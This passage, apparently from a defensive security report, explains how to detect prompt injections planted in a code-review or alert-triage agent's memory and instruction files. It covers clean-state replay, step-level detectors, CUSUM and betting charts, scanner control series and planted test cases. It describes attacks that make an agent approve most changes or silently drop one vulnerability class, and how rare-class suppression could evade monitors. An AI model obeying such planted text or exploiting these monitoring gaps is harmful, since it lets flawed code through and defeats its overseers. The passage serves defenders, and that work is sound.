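In a clean-state replay, the defender has the agent judge the same items again with its memory and instruction files reset to a trusted version:

1. Freeze a set of items, including any search results the agent used. Old items are suitable, because a persistent injection can affect whatever the agent reads.
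2. Restore the memory and instruction files from before the suspected date in a separate environment. If a library or setup script can rewrite them, restore that too.
3. Have the agent judge every item with the current state and with the trusted one, using the same model version and prompt. Start each item from a fresh copy of the state and turn off memory writes, so that one item can't affect the next.
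4. Compare the verdicts, both overall and for each vulnerability class.
5. Add the newer entries back to the trusted state one at a time, and see which one makes the shift return.

An empty memory is a poor choice of trusted state. For example, a review agent may have noted in memory that one folder contains deliberately vulnerable test code. Without that note, it would flag the folder every time, and the defender might wrongly blame an attack for the stricter verdicts.

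Suppose the agent approves 790 of 1,000 frozen changes with its current state and 735 with the trusted state. It approves 65 changes only with the current state and 10 only with the trusted one. Chance alone would be expected to split these 75 changes evenly, and the observed split is more than six standard deviations from that.

Ordinary notes also change verdicts, so that calculation doesn't prove that someone planted an entry. As a control, the defender can compare two older snapshots, both from before the shift and as far apart in time as the original pair. If they differ on 40 verdicts, split 22 to 18, normal additions to the memory probably don't explain the new result.

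To find the cause, the defender can separately test each memory entry added since the trusted snapshot on the 65 affected changes. If there are 30 new entries, this takes 1,950 judgements, which would cost about $25 at the 1.3 cents per call that Canale paid for alert triage, though code reviews may cost more. Some of the 65 verdicts will have changed by chance, so the defender also needs to rerun all 65 changes with no entry added. A harmless entry should give about the same number of approvals as that run.

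Adding entries one at a time won't find every cause, because some entries become harmful only when an agent retrieves them together (Gao and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues). The defender can also start from the current state and remove one entry at a time.

| What is in memory | Adding one entry to the trusted state | Removing one entry from the current state |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | The shift returns | The shift disappears |
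| Several copies of it | Each copy brings the shift back | Nothing changes, because other copies remain |
| Two entries that work only together | Nothing changes | Removing either one ends the shift |

A memory system may also have rewritten an old entry to include planted text, so the defender should compare the contents of entries as well as their dates. An entry may have more influence during the test than it had in practice, because a smaller memory has fewer other entries for the agent to retrieve instead. To help judge this, the defender can check how often the agent retrieved the entry before the replay.

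Automated tools can do part of this work. Roy and Basu cite MemAudit, by Tan and colleagues. After an agent has behaved harmfully, MemAudit looks for the memory entries responsible by testing what would have happened without an entry and by checking for entries that don't fit with the rest.

Resetting the memory doesn't reverse the verdicts the agent has already given. El Hamraoui and colleagues make a similar point about agents that send emails or change databases, and their recovery method passes a case to a person if the agent took any such action after going off course. An approval that lets someone merge code should also go to a person. That review could start with the 65 changes that the agent approved only with its current state, then move on to similar changes outside the frozen set.

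### What the operator must have recorded

Clean-state replay is possible only if the operator kept the right records before anyone suspected an attack.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Memory and instruction files at the start of each session | Provides states to restore and dates each change |
| Every memory write, with the session and the item the agent was reading | Connects a harmful entry to its source |
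| The entries retrieved for each verdict | Shows which verdicts an entry could have affected |
| Each item and search result, as the agent read it | Allows the agent to judge the same evidence again |
| Model version, operator's prompt and verdict | Rules out other causes |

The copy of the instruction files has to come from the environment where the agent runs. In NVIDIA's simulation, the project's version history would not have contained the altered AGENTS.md.

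A list of the tools an agent called is not enough to identify what caused its actions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that used only such lists to find actions based on memory. The same warning pattern appeared in 7 of 20 sessions in which the attack was in the prompt rather than in memory, and whenever an agent used its memory to send a harmless message. The detector could still narrow down which sessions to examine.

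Records also have to be kept long enough to trace a planted entry to its source. Microsoft provides searches for emails and chat messages containing links with memory-related prompts, and for clicks on those links, but the searches cover at most 30 days of raw data. An entry planted two months ago could still affect verdicts after the record of the click is gone.

### Detectors that read the agent's steps

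Clean-state replay needs many repeated judgements. A detector can instead search the log of a single session for the point at which the agent began acting for someone else. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a dataset for training such detectors. It contains 12,536 synthetic sessions with 71,024 steps, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each step records the agent's reasoning, the tool it used, and the tool's input and output.

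Every step has one of four labels. A benign step serves the user's task. An injection point is a step where the agent reads planted text that it later follows, and a hijacked step serves the attacker. A failed injection is a step where the agent reads planted text and refuses to follow it.

The dataset has 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed ones, 4,000 ordinary sessions, and 1,500 harmless sessions that resemble attacks. In some attacks the agent acts for the attacker until the session ends. In others it recovers after one or two steps, or continues its task and takes a single hijacked step later.

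Llama 3.3 70B generated all the sessions and their labels. The researchers checked 1,200 sessions by hand and found 99.6% correctly labelled. They had also asked the same model to check every session, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless sessions that resemble attacks. A defender who asks a language model to search logs for injections could also get many false alarms.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) then trained a small detector on this data. DriftNet reads a whole session, decides whether an injection succeeded and labels each step. It uses the text of the steps and four simple measures of whether the agent sent anything to an email address or website outside the user's known contacts.

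The test used 1,722 sessions based on tasks that did not appear in training. DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and raised 14 false alarms among the other 947 sessions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.983. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacks and flagged none of the 218 failed attacks. A simpler detector based on keywords and outside addresses caught 57.9% of the attacks, but only 11.1% of those in which the agent recovered.

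Successful attacks made up 45% of the test sessions, a far larger share than most operators would see. If 10 of 1,000 real sessions contained a successful attack and the error rates stayed the same, DriftNet would catch about 10 attacks and raise about 15 false alarms.

Patterns in the data may also have made the test easier. Each invented session has a user, a company and contacts, and in four of the five domains the same names mostly appear in one category. A lookup that used only these details distinguished successful attacks from other sessions with 86.9% accuracy on DriftNet's test data, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. DriftNet's four measures ignore names, but DriftNet also reads text that includes them.

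A detector can't use names to find the step that contains the injection, but it can use position. Planted text nearly always appears at the third step when the agent stays hijacked to the end, and at the second step in other attacks. A rule based only on this pattern would find the right step in about 95% of the dataset's successful attacks, which makes the 98.7% result less impressive. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge both regularities but have not tested DriftNet on real agents or against attackers who try to evade it.

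### When the only symptom is a wrong verdict

Sending data to a stranger leaves an obviously unusual step in an agent's log, but a review agent that wrongly approves a change may read the same files and call the same tools as usual, with only the final verdict changed. DriftNet's four measures would not detect this, because the agent contacts nobody outside the organisation.

DriftNet's mistakes suggest that this matters. It missed 12 attacks, and in 11 of them the agent had taken only internal actions, such as moving an email or running a test. However, in nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so the labels may partly explain the misses.

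Two groups of attacks in the dataset seem closer to a wrong verdict. In one, a false fact sends the agent down a legitimate but wrong path, and in the other, a false premise changes its priorities. DriftNet caught all 107 attacks in the first group and 99.2% of the 129 in the second. But the attacks, which were generated by a model, often don't match these descriptions. In about half of each group, the agent sent something to an outside address, so the high scores don't show that DriftNet can recognise a purely internal wrong decision.

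A persistent injection may have entered memory or an instruction file weeks before the wrong verdict. AgentDrift excludes attacks that pass through memory, and all its successful attacks include an injection point in the same session. In the systems that Yang and colleagues tested, retrieved entries appear before the agent's first step. DriftNet takes only the steps as input, so it would miss such an entry unless the agent repeated it in its reasoning.

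A detector of this kind might still help find the earlier session in which the planted text entered. If the agent read the text and then used a tool to save it, the log would contain both an injection point and a hijacked step. If the memory system saved the text automatically after the session, the log would contain no hijacked step, and the operator would have to rely on the record of memory writes to trace an entry identified by clean-state replay.

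## Monitoring a stream of verdicts: a worked example

Paired re-runs and clean-state replay take time, so a defender needs a reason to start one. A running record of the agent's verdicts can provide that reason. In this invented example, a review agent judges 400 code changes a week, or 80 each working day, and flags 30% of them. It approves 280 in an average week. If the verdicts are independent, the weekly count of approvals has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 9.2.

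### Blanket approval

A persistent injection now makes the agent approve nearly everything. Without the injection, the chance that the next 20 verdicts would all be approvals is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. But a run of 20 can start at any verdict, so a defender who watches for one continuously will see one by chance about every 4,200 changes, or every ten weeks. Waiting for 20 straight approvals also wastes evidence, because a single flag restarts the count even if 19 approvals came before it and 19 more follow.

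A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart makes better use of the same verdicts. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the method to Page (1954) and the version for yes-or-no outcomes to Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999), and applies it to deciding when a language-model agent should retire an item from its memory. Each verdict gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that verdict would be after the attack than before it. If the normal approval rate is 0.70 and the defender expects an attack to raise it to 0.95, the scores are:

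approval: ln(0.95 / 0.70) = +0.305

flag: ln(0.05 / 0.30) = −1.79

The defender adds each score to a running total, S, and sets the total back to zero whenever it goes negative:

new S = max(0, old S + score)

The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and S starting at zero, 17 straight approvals trigger the alarm. A flag cancels about six approvals instead of all of them. For example, after ten approvals S is 3.05, a flag lowers it to 1.26, and 13 more approvals bring it past 5.

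The reset matters because the total normally falls by an average of 0.32 per verdict (0.7 × 0.305 − 0.3 × 1.79). Without a reset, it would be near −130 after one ordinary week. An attack that increased approvals to 95% would then raise the total by an average of only 0.20 per verdict, so it would take about 650 verdicts to return to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which uses CUSUM on radio signals, gives this delay as the reason for the reset.

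### Choosing a threshold and a target

The usual measure of such a chart is its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real shift in the verdicts. For independent verdicts, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 1,000 changes, or every two and a half weeks, and many teams would soon stop investigating the alarms. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces this to about one a year.

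The higher threshold adds little delay. If approvals jump to 95%, the alarm comes after an average of 39 verdicts, about half a working day, compared with 24 at the lower threshold. In those 39 verdicts, the agent approves about ten changes that it would normally have flagged. Raising an alarm after 24 or 25 approvals in a row would give a similar false-alarm rate but take about 50 verdicts to detect the same jump.

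The choice of 0.95 has a larger effect than the choice of threshold. This chart rises on average only if the agent approves more than 85% of changes, so it responds slowly to an injection that raises approvals to 80%. Bourazas (2026) states in the *Statistical Process Control* lecture slides that, in general, a CUSUM chart designed for a given shift detects that shift faster than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate. The table compares two charts, each with a threshold that allows about one false alarm a year.

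| Approval rate after the change | Verdicts to an alarm, chart designed for 95% | Verdicts to an alarm, chart designed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | 46 |
| 95% | 39 | 57 |
| 80% | about 600 | about 200 |
| 70% (no change) | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |

A defender can run both charts and accept up to two false alarms a year. The defender should also add a third chart to detect falling approvals, since planted text made one of the models in Cloudflare's test stricter.

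CUSUM detects small shifts faster than a chart of weekly totals. *CUSUM Control Charts*, from the documentation for the statistics program JMP, recommends it for small and gradual changes. Suppose approvals rise from 70% to 73%, or 12 extra a week. A weekly chart with a limit three standard deviations above the average would take about 25 weeks to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart designed to detect a rise to 73%, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about six.

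### Class suppression

Suppose the injection stops the agent from reporting SQL injection and has no other effect. If 1% of changes contain that flaw and the agent catches 90% of them, it normally makes 3.6 such reports a week. Losing all of them lowers the overall flag rate from 30% to 29.1%. The weekly flag rate has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so a drop this small can't be distinguished from normal variation in any one week.

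Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest change a simple test can detect:

δ = (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / √n

Here n is the number of verdicts, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single verdict before and after the change. z₁ depends on the permitted false-alarm rate and z₂ on the desired chance of detection; for rates of 5% and 80%, they are 1.645 and 0.842. With one week of verdicts, the smallest detectable fall in the flag rate is 5.6 points. To detect a fall of 0.9 points, the defender needs about 16,000 verdicts, or 40 weeks' worth.

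Counting the class separately is far quicker. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number. The chance of a week without a SQL injection report is therefore e⁻³·⁶, or 2.7%, and the chance of two such weeks in a row is e⁻⁷·², or about 0.07%. The table shows how quickly this advantage shrinks for rarer flaws, assuming the agent catches 90% of each.

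| Share of changes with the flaw | Reports expected a week | Chance of an empty week | Silence needed for a probability of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 2.7% | 2 weeks |
| 0.3% | 1.08 | 34% | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.36 | 70% | 19 weeks |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 96% | 3.7 years |

Waiting for a silence is not a serious defence for the last two rows. An attacker who knows which flaws are rare in a codebase could suppress reports of one, exploit it, and remove the planted text before the count provided any evidence.

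Partial suppression also takes longer to find. If the agent still reports half of the SQL injection flaws, weeks with no reports remain fairly unusual, and a CUSUM chart of the weekly counts works better. A chart designed to detect a fall from 3.6 to 1.8 reports a week adds 1.8 each week and subtracts 0.69 for each report. With a threshold of 4, it would take roughly two months to detect the fall.

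*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same dilution in an experiment on the quality of language-model answers. The answers covered six topics and received scores on five criteria, and quality fell on one criterion in one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the mild version of this fall, whether it checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers with its expensive judge. A monitor that kept a separate record for each topic and criterion detected it at all three checking rates, although not in every run.

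### Fifty classes at once

A team that monitors SQL injection will want to monitor other flaws too. If it checks 50 classes of flaw every week and each check has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, it should expect 50 × 52 × 0.001 = 2.6 false alarms a year. This assumes each class has a window long enough to keep the chance of a false alarm that low. A rule that treated one empty week as suspicious would raise alarms for the rare classes almost constantly.

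Stricter limits add little delay for common flaws. To divide the false-alarm rate by ten, the defender has to wait until another ln(10), or about 2.3, reports would normally have arrived. That takes less than five days for SQL injection but more than six weeks for a class ten times rarer. The defender may therefore want strict limits for the common classes and looser ones for a few rare and dangerous classes, since the yearly number of false alarms is the sum over all the checks.

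A monitor can also track the mix of classes. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated agents that made 400 decisions per step, choosing among eight kinds of action, one of which was prohibited. A measure of the whole distribution gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, while a count of the prohibited action gave 12. But the permitted actions shifted first by design, which favours the broader measure. Suppressing a single rare class would change the whole distribution very little.

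### Uneven arrivals and slow changes

Independence is the weakest assumption so far. With the variance factor of 1.9 calculated earlier for clusters of ten, the standard deviation of weekly approvals rises from 9.2 to 12.6. Clustering can affect rare classes more. If one developer tends to repeat a mistake, so that SQL injection reports arrive in groups of three, only 1.2 groups arrive a week. The probability of two weeks without a report is then 9% instead of 0.07%, and it takes nearly six weeks without one for the probability to fall to 0.001.

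Batches can also set off the CUSUM chart. Suppose an automated account submits 30 harmless library updates in a row, and the agent normally approves 95% of that account's changes. In a quarter of such batches, the first 27 verdicts will all be approvals, enough to set off an alarm at a threshold of 8. The defender can avoid this by scoring each source against its own normal approval rate. For a source with a normal rate of 95% and a feared rate of 99%, an approval adds only 0.04 to the sum.

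Holidays also cause false alarms. In two quiet weeks with 150 changes each, the agent should make only 2.7 SQL injection reports, and the chance of none is about 7%. Counting changes since the last report, rather than weeks, solves this. The limit for SQL injection then becomes about 770 changes without a report.

The normal rate is itself an estimate. The average of 3.6 a week might come from 36 SQL injection reports over ten weeks, but the true rate could plausibly be 2.7. In that case, two weeks without a report are six times as likely as the defender thinks. For a class with only three or four reports in its whole history, the calculated probability is very unreliable.

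A defender who keeps updating the baseline can miss a gradual shift. If approvals rise by half a point a week, each week is only 2.25 points, or about one standard deviation, above the average of the previous eight, however long the drift continues. Against a fixed baseline, the same drift passes three standard deviations after 14 weeks. So the baseline should change only after someone has found a legitimate reason for the new level.

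An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a common alternative for detecting slow changes. It averages all past counts but gives recent ones more weight. In tests on simulated agents, *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) found that an EWMA monitor took an average of 9.8 seconds to detect that an agent was drifting from its goal, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits. Its false-positive rate was 2.8%, compared with 4.5% for fixed limits.

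### Checking the chart every day

Repeated checking creates false alarms even when each check is sound. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly on independent data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li ran a rolling-window test on streams of scores from an AI judge, repeating it at the 5% level after every new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

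Anytime-valid tests let a defender check for a change as often as they like. One such test works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The defender starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 after each approval and by 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 after each flag. If the approval rate is still 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.36 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20, however many verdicts arrive. If the defender raises an alarm at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

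This bet has the same weakness as a CUSUM chart without a reset. After a few normal weeks, almost nothing is left of the original unit, so an attack that starts then would go unnoticed for a long time. An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet at every observation, but its guarantee is weaker. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) states that if the alarm level is 1/α units, false alarms are at least 1/α observations apart on average.

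The CUSUM total is the logarithm of the most successful of these bets, so a threshold of 5 corresponds to e⁵, or 148 units. The guarantee is an average of at least 148 verdicts between false alarms, much less than the figure of about 1,000 calculated above. At a threshold of 8, the guarantee is 2,981 verdicts and the calculated figure is about 20,000. The defender can rely on the higher figures only if the verdicts are independent. Even the guarantee assumes that, if nothing has changed, each verdict has a 70% chance of being an approval whatever came before. Clustered submissions violate this assumption.

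The betting approach also handles many classes easily. Li's monitor ran 30 separate bets, one for each topic and criterion, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, so each bet had to reach 300 units instead of 10. A real, lasting change makes the money grow exponentially, so the higher threshold adds a fixed delay rather than multiplying the waiting time by 30.

### Fewer vulnerabilities or fewer reports?

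Two weeks without a SQL injection report could mean that the developers have started using a safer database library. The agent's counts can't rule this out, however long the gap lasts, but a control series can, because it counts SQL injection reports on the same code changes from a source that injected text cannot influence, such as a static code scanner.

Suppose the scanner finds SQL injection in an average of three changes a week, and the agent has historically reported the flaw in 70% of them. The defender looks only at these flagged changes and measures how often the agent also reports the flaw.

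| Two weeks | Changes flagged by the scanner | Of those, reported by the agent | Chance that an unchanged agent reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 4 | – |
| Class suppression | 6 | 0 | 0.3⁶ = 0.0007 |
| Safer code | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The agent reports nothing in either of the last two rows. If the code has become safer, the scanner also flags fewer changes, and one missed report proves nothing. Under class suppression, the scanner still flags six changes, and the agent's failure to report any of them is strong evidence. A holiday week with few changes doesn't distort the comparison, because the defender counts agreement only among the changes that arrived. A person could also read the six disputed changes, which could settle the question without statistics.

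The comparison has limits. A scanner update that adds false warnings will lower the agreement rate without any attack, so the defender should log the scanner's version. Many scanners skip lines marked with a suppression comment, so the control scan has to ignore such comments. A scanner may have no rule for some flaws, such as a missing permission check that only someone who knows the application would notice. A control series doesn't speed up the detection of rare flaws, since six findings of a class ten times rarer would still take 20 weeks to accumulate.

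Li tested a different control series, for a company that uses an AI judge to score its AI product. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. To tell which, Li had the judge regularly score a fixed set of old items with human ratings, called anchors. A change in the product cannot affect the judge's scores on these items, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. The results are directly relevant to review agents, with the incoming code in place of the product and the agent in place of the judge.

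In the first test, Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another that was slightly more generous. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth live item, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Two of the 60 alarms on assistant answers seem to have come before the switch, because another comparison in the paper counts 58 detections. The alarm typically came about 500 items after the switch, or nine days at 400 changes a week. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20th item, the monitor detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

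In the second, harder test, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered the live scores as well, so the product seemed to get worse. After an alarm on the live scores, the monitor waited up to 300 items to see whether the anchors would shift too. It correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers, compared with 91 when it waited only 50 items. On summaries, it was right in all 120 runs in the paper's table, although the text gives the number of runs as 240.

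Like any fixed set of old items, anchors can reveal a persistent prompt injection but not text planted only in new submissions. They could also miss a persistent injection that suppressed only one class of finding, such as SQL injection, because a random sample of 200 old changes would include only about two with that flaw. A defender would have to add planted cases of it.

### How well monitoring has worked on language models

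No one appears to have published a trial of these charts on the verdicts of a working code reviewer or alert-triage agent. Related trials have had mixed results.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), the study closest in purpose, tested monitors for safety classifiers, which decide whether text is harmful. On 100 streams containing attacks, two of the monitors detected the attack every time, but typically only when attacks made up 12% to 13% of the items. At 400 changes a week, that would be about 50 malicious submissions. On 90 streams without drift, one of the two raised no false alarms and the other raised 14. A third method raised an alarm on all 90, so its alarms would have been useless for detecting attacks.

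Zhou and colleagues used real data from a hospital where AI drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. They built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for as the notes arrived detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One of them also generated a written description of the change, which said that the new drafts were more concise and that doctors removed less unnecessary text. A similar monitor applied to a review agent's written findings might detect softened summaries, which leave the counts unchanged. Someone would need to interpret its output, since Zhou and colleagues warn that a described shift may only accompany the real cause.

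CUSUM did less well when each stream was short. Şenol had language models answer a question on each of 100 turns in a conversation and tried to detect a fall in accuracy. In simulations with a normal accuracy of 80%, accuracy had to drop by about 50 points for the monitors to catch the fall within 33 turns at least 80% of the time. Pooling six conversations lowered the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. Changes are easier to detect overall in a review agent with 400 verdicts a week, but a rare vulnerability class gives the defender as little data as one short conversation.

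In Şenol's experiments, models that kept the full conversation began to lose accuracy from the first turns, before the monitors had a normal period to compare with. If an injection is already in a review agent's memory when the defender measures the baseline, the altered verdicts will count as normal on the charts. The models' answers also stayed consistent as their accuracy fell. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An agent that approves everything would also be extremely consistent, so consistent verdicts don't show that an agent is working correctly.

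In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM alarms to the steps of 2,823 agent sessions. The alarms worked best when a failure developed over many steps, but they depended heavily on the model. A monitor calibrated on one small open model raised false alarms in 75% of healthy sessions on another, and it ranked sessions at close to chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked them well. A defender should therefore measure a new baseline after every model update, once other checks have ruled out an injection.

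Where Dubey could write direct checks, they did better than the statistical monitor. A program that recalculated each session's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy sessions. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy sessions. Comparing an agent's reports with a scanner's findings is the same kind of check.

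Products described as drift detectors may monitor something other than an agent's verdicts. The detector in *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) scores the prompts that users give a coding agent, so it would not detect a change in the agent's verdicts if the prompts stayed the same.

A monitor that raises no false alarms during a trial may still have a high false-alarm rate. Şenol calculates that after n streams without an alarm, the rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. That limit is 22% for 12 streams. For 52 weeks without an alarm, it is 5.6% a week, or almost three false alarms a year.

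### Tracing a shift to its cause

An alarm shows that the stream has changed, but the defender still has to find out why. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several parts of a deployed system that can change, including its prompts, model, tools, retrieved material and refusal policy. Several can change in the same week, so finding one cause doesn't rule out an injection.

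Model updates are the easiest to test for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities of the possible answers, which reveals changes as small as one step of further training. This method works only with providers that disclose those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to detect changes from a single output token, including edits to the system prompt. Neither test shows whether the new model is a better or worse reviewer.

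To check whether a new model is less accurate than the old one, the defender can compare their verdicts on saved changes. If the models agree on 900 of 1,000 changes, a person has to judge only the other 100, because matching verdicts cannot make one model more accurate than the other. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a test on this idea. The test raised no false alarms in 2,406 trials in which the new model was no worse than the old one, although the study used small language models.

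The table shows what the defender should expect to see after the number of SQL injection reports falls. "Saved changes" are old submissions that the agent judges again.

| Cause | Scanner's findings | Verdicts on saved changes | Other signs | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in submissions | Steady | Steady | Missed flaws share a passage or an author | Paired re-run with placebo edits |
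| Persistent injection | Steady | Shift | Only agents that share the memory or file change | Clean-state replay |
| Model update | Steady | Shift | Every agent on that model changes | Saved prompts sent directly to the API |
| Prompt edit | Steady | Shift | Starts on the date of a logged edit | Same changes judged with the old wording |
| New workload | Change with the mix | Steady | New repositories, languages or file sizes | Rates for each source, combined with fixed weights |
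| Better code | Fall | Steady | Agent and scanner agree as often as before | Expert review of a random sample of new changes |

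## Testing an agent with planted cases

When a flaw appears in only one change in 1,000, a review agent can stop reporting it for months before the lack of reports looks suspicious. A defender can detect the change sooner with planted cases, which are test items with known correct verdicts mixed into the agent's normal work. If the agent normally catches 90% of planted SQL injection flaws, the chance that it misses three independent ones in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001. The defender can run all three in an afternoon, even if developers rarely make that mistake.

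Software testers used a similar method, error seeding, in the 1970s. They added known bugs to a program and used the share of these that testing found to estimate how many real bugs remained. If they found 40 of 50 planted bugs and 80 real ones, they estimated that they had found 80% of the real bugs and that about 20 remained. The estimate fails if the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones, and planted cases for AI agents have the same weakness.

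### Threats projected into real bags

Many airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection. The system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was inserted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image.

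In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more inserted threats also did better in the covert tests. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

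However, the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted ones. The inserted threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners or following a trend, but they overstated the share of real threats the screeners would find. Planted flaws could easily overstate a review agent's detection rate in the same way.

The test also became less informative as the average hit rate rose. At first, about 100 inserted threats per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. By the last half-year, it took 189. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had got used to the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

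Some inserted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. By their ratings, 34% of the images contained a visible error or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat inserted among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. A screener who learns to spot these errors can get a good score without getting better at finding weapons.

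### When threats are rare

Airports also insert threats because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. False alarms usually fall too when targets are rare, as the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports, so much of the effect is a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target.

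Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and gave feedback on them, the students missed fewer targets in the 250 ordinary displays. In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, the students didn't get better at finding the other one.

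The benefit isn't certain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

The comparison with AI agents is only an analogy. An agent that starts each review in a new session has no experience of how rare flaws are, so planted cases probably won't make it more alert. They are useful for measuring what the agent catches. A defender has to measure each vulnerability class separately, because an agent that has stopped reporting SQL injection will still catch the planted use-after-free errors it would have caught before.

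### Choosing the cases

The best difficulty for planted cases depends on the kind of shift the defender wants to find. The table shows how many misses in a row it takes for the probability of such a run to fall to 0.001 or less, and how many cases it takes to detect a rise of 0.5 standard deviations in the agent's threshold. The numbers in the last column are for a 5% false-alarm rate and at least an 80% chance of detection.

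| Normal detection rate on the cases | Straight misses needed | Cases needed to detect the threshold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 | about 115 |
| 90% | 3 | about 50 |
| 70% | 6 | about 40 |
| 50% | 10 | about 40 |

Easy cases are better for detecting class suppression because the agent normally misses very few of them. They are poor at detecting a threshold shift because the agent will still catch most of them after its threshold rises. A test set with a few easy cases in every class and a larger pool of moderately hard ones would test for both.

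Three misses in a row will also happen by chance if the defender runs enough cases. One case per working day in each of 50 classes makes 12,500 cases a year, and an unchanged agent with a 90% detection rate would produce about 11 runs of three misses. After such a run, the defender can try more cases from that class, which should quickly show whether the agent has stopped reporting it. At Canale's price of 1.3 cents a call, 50 cases would cost 65 cents a day.

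The cases should resemble the agent's real work. For example, the defender can take a vulnerability that the project's developers have already fixed and put it back into a copy of the current code. File sizes, programming languages and descriptions should match those of ordinary submissions. A flaw in a file that nobody would normally touch would look planted.

Planted alerts for a triage agent also need matching evidence. If the agent searches the logs for an invented attack and finds nothing, it may close the alert for that reason. Most of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed alerts about real attacks for the same reason.

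### Running them without side effects

A persistent injection affects planted cases only if the agent judges them with its live memory and instruction files. A test system that loads clean copies of these files would give good results even if the working agent had stopped reporting a whole class of problems. Memory systems retrieve entries by topic, so the cases also need to cover the topics that the agent's memory might contain.

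As in clean-state replay, each case should start from a fresh copy of the memory, but here the defender copies the live memory and discards the copy after the test. Otherwise the agent might record that a certain folder contains deliberate flaws, or that a certain account submits test cases, and use this in later work. For the same reason, the agent should not get the immediate feedback that airport screeners get.

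A planted flaw must never reach production. The risk is serious where the agent's approval counts toward a merge, since the cases that matter most are the ones it wrongly approves. The defender can submit planted flaws in a private copy of the repository that can't be merged into the real one. If they have to go into the real repository, a separate program should block the merge using a list of planted flaws that the agent can't read. Planted alerts need similar protection, so that a correct verdict doesn't disconnect a working server.

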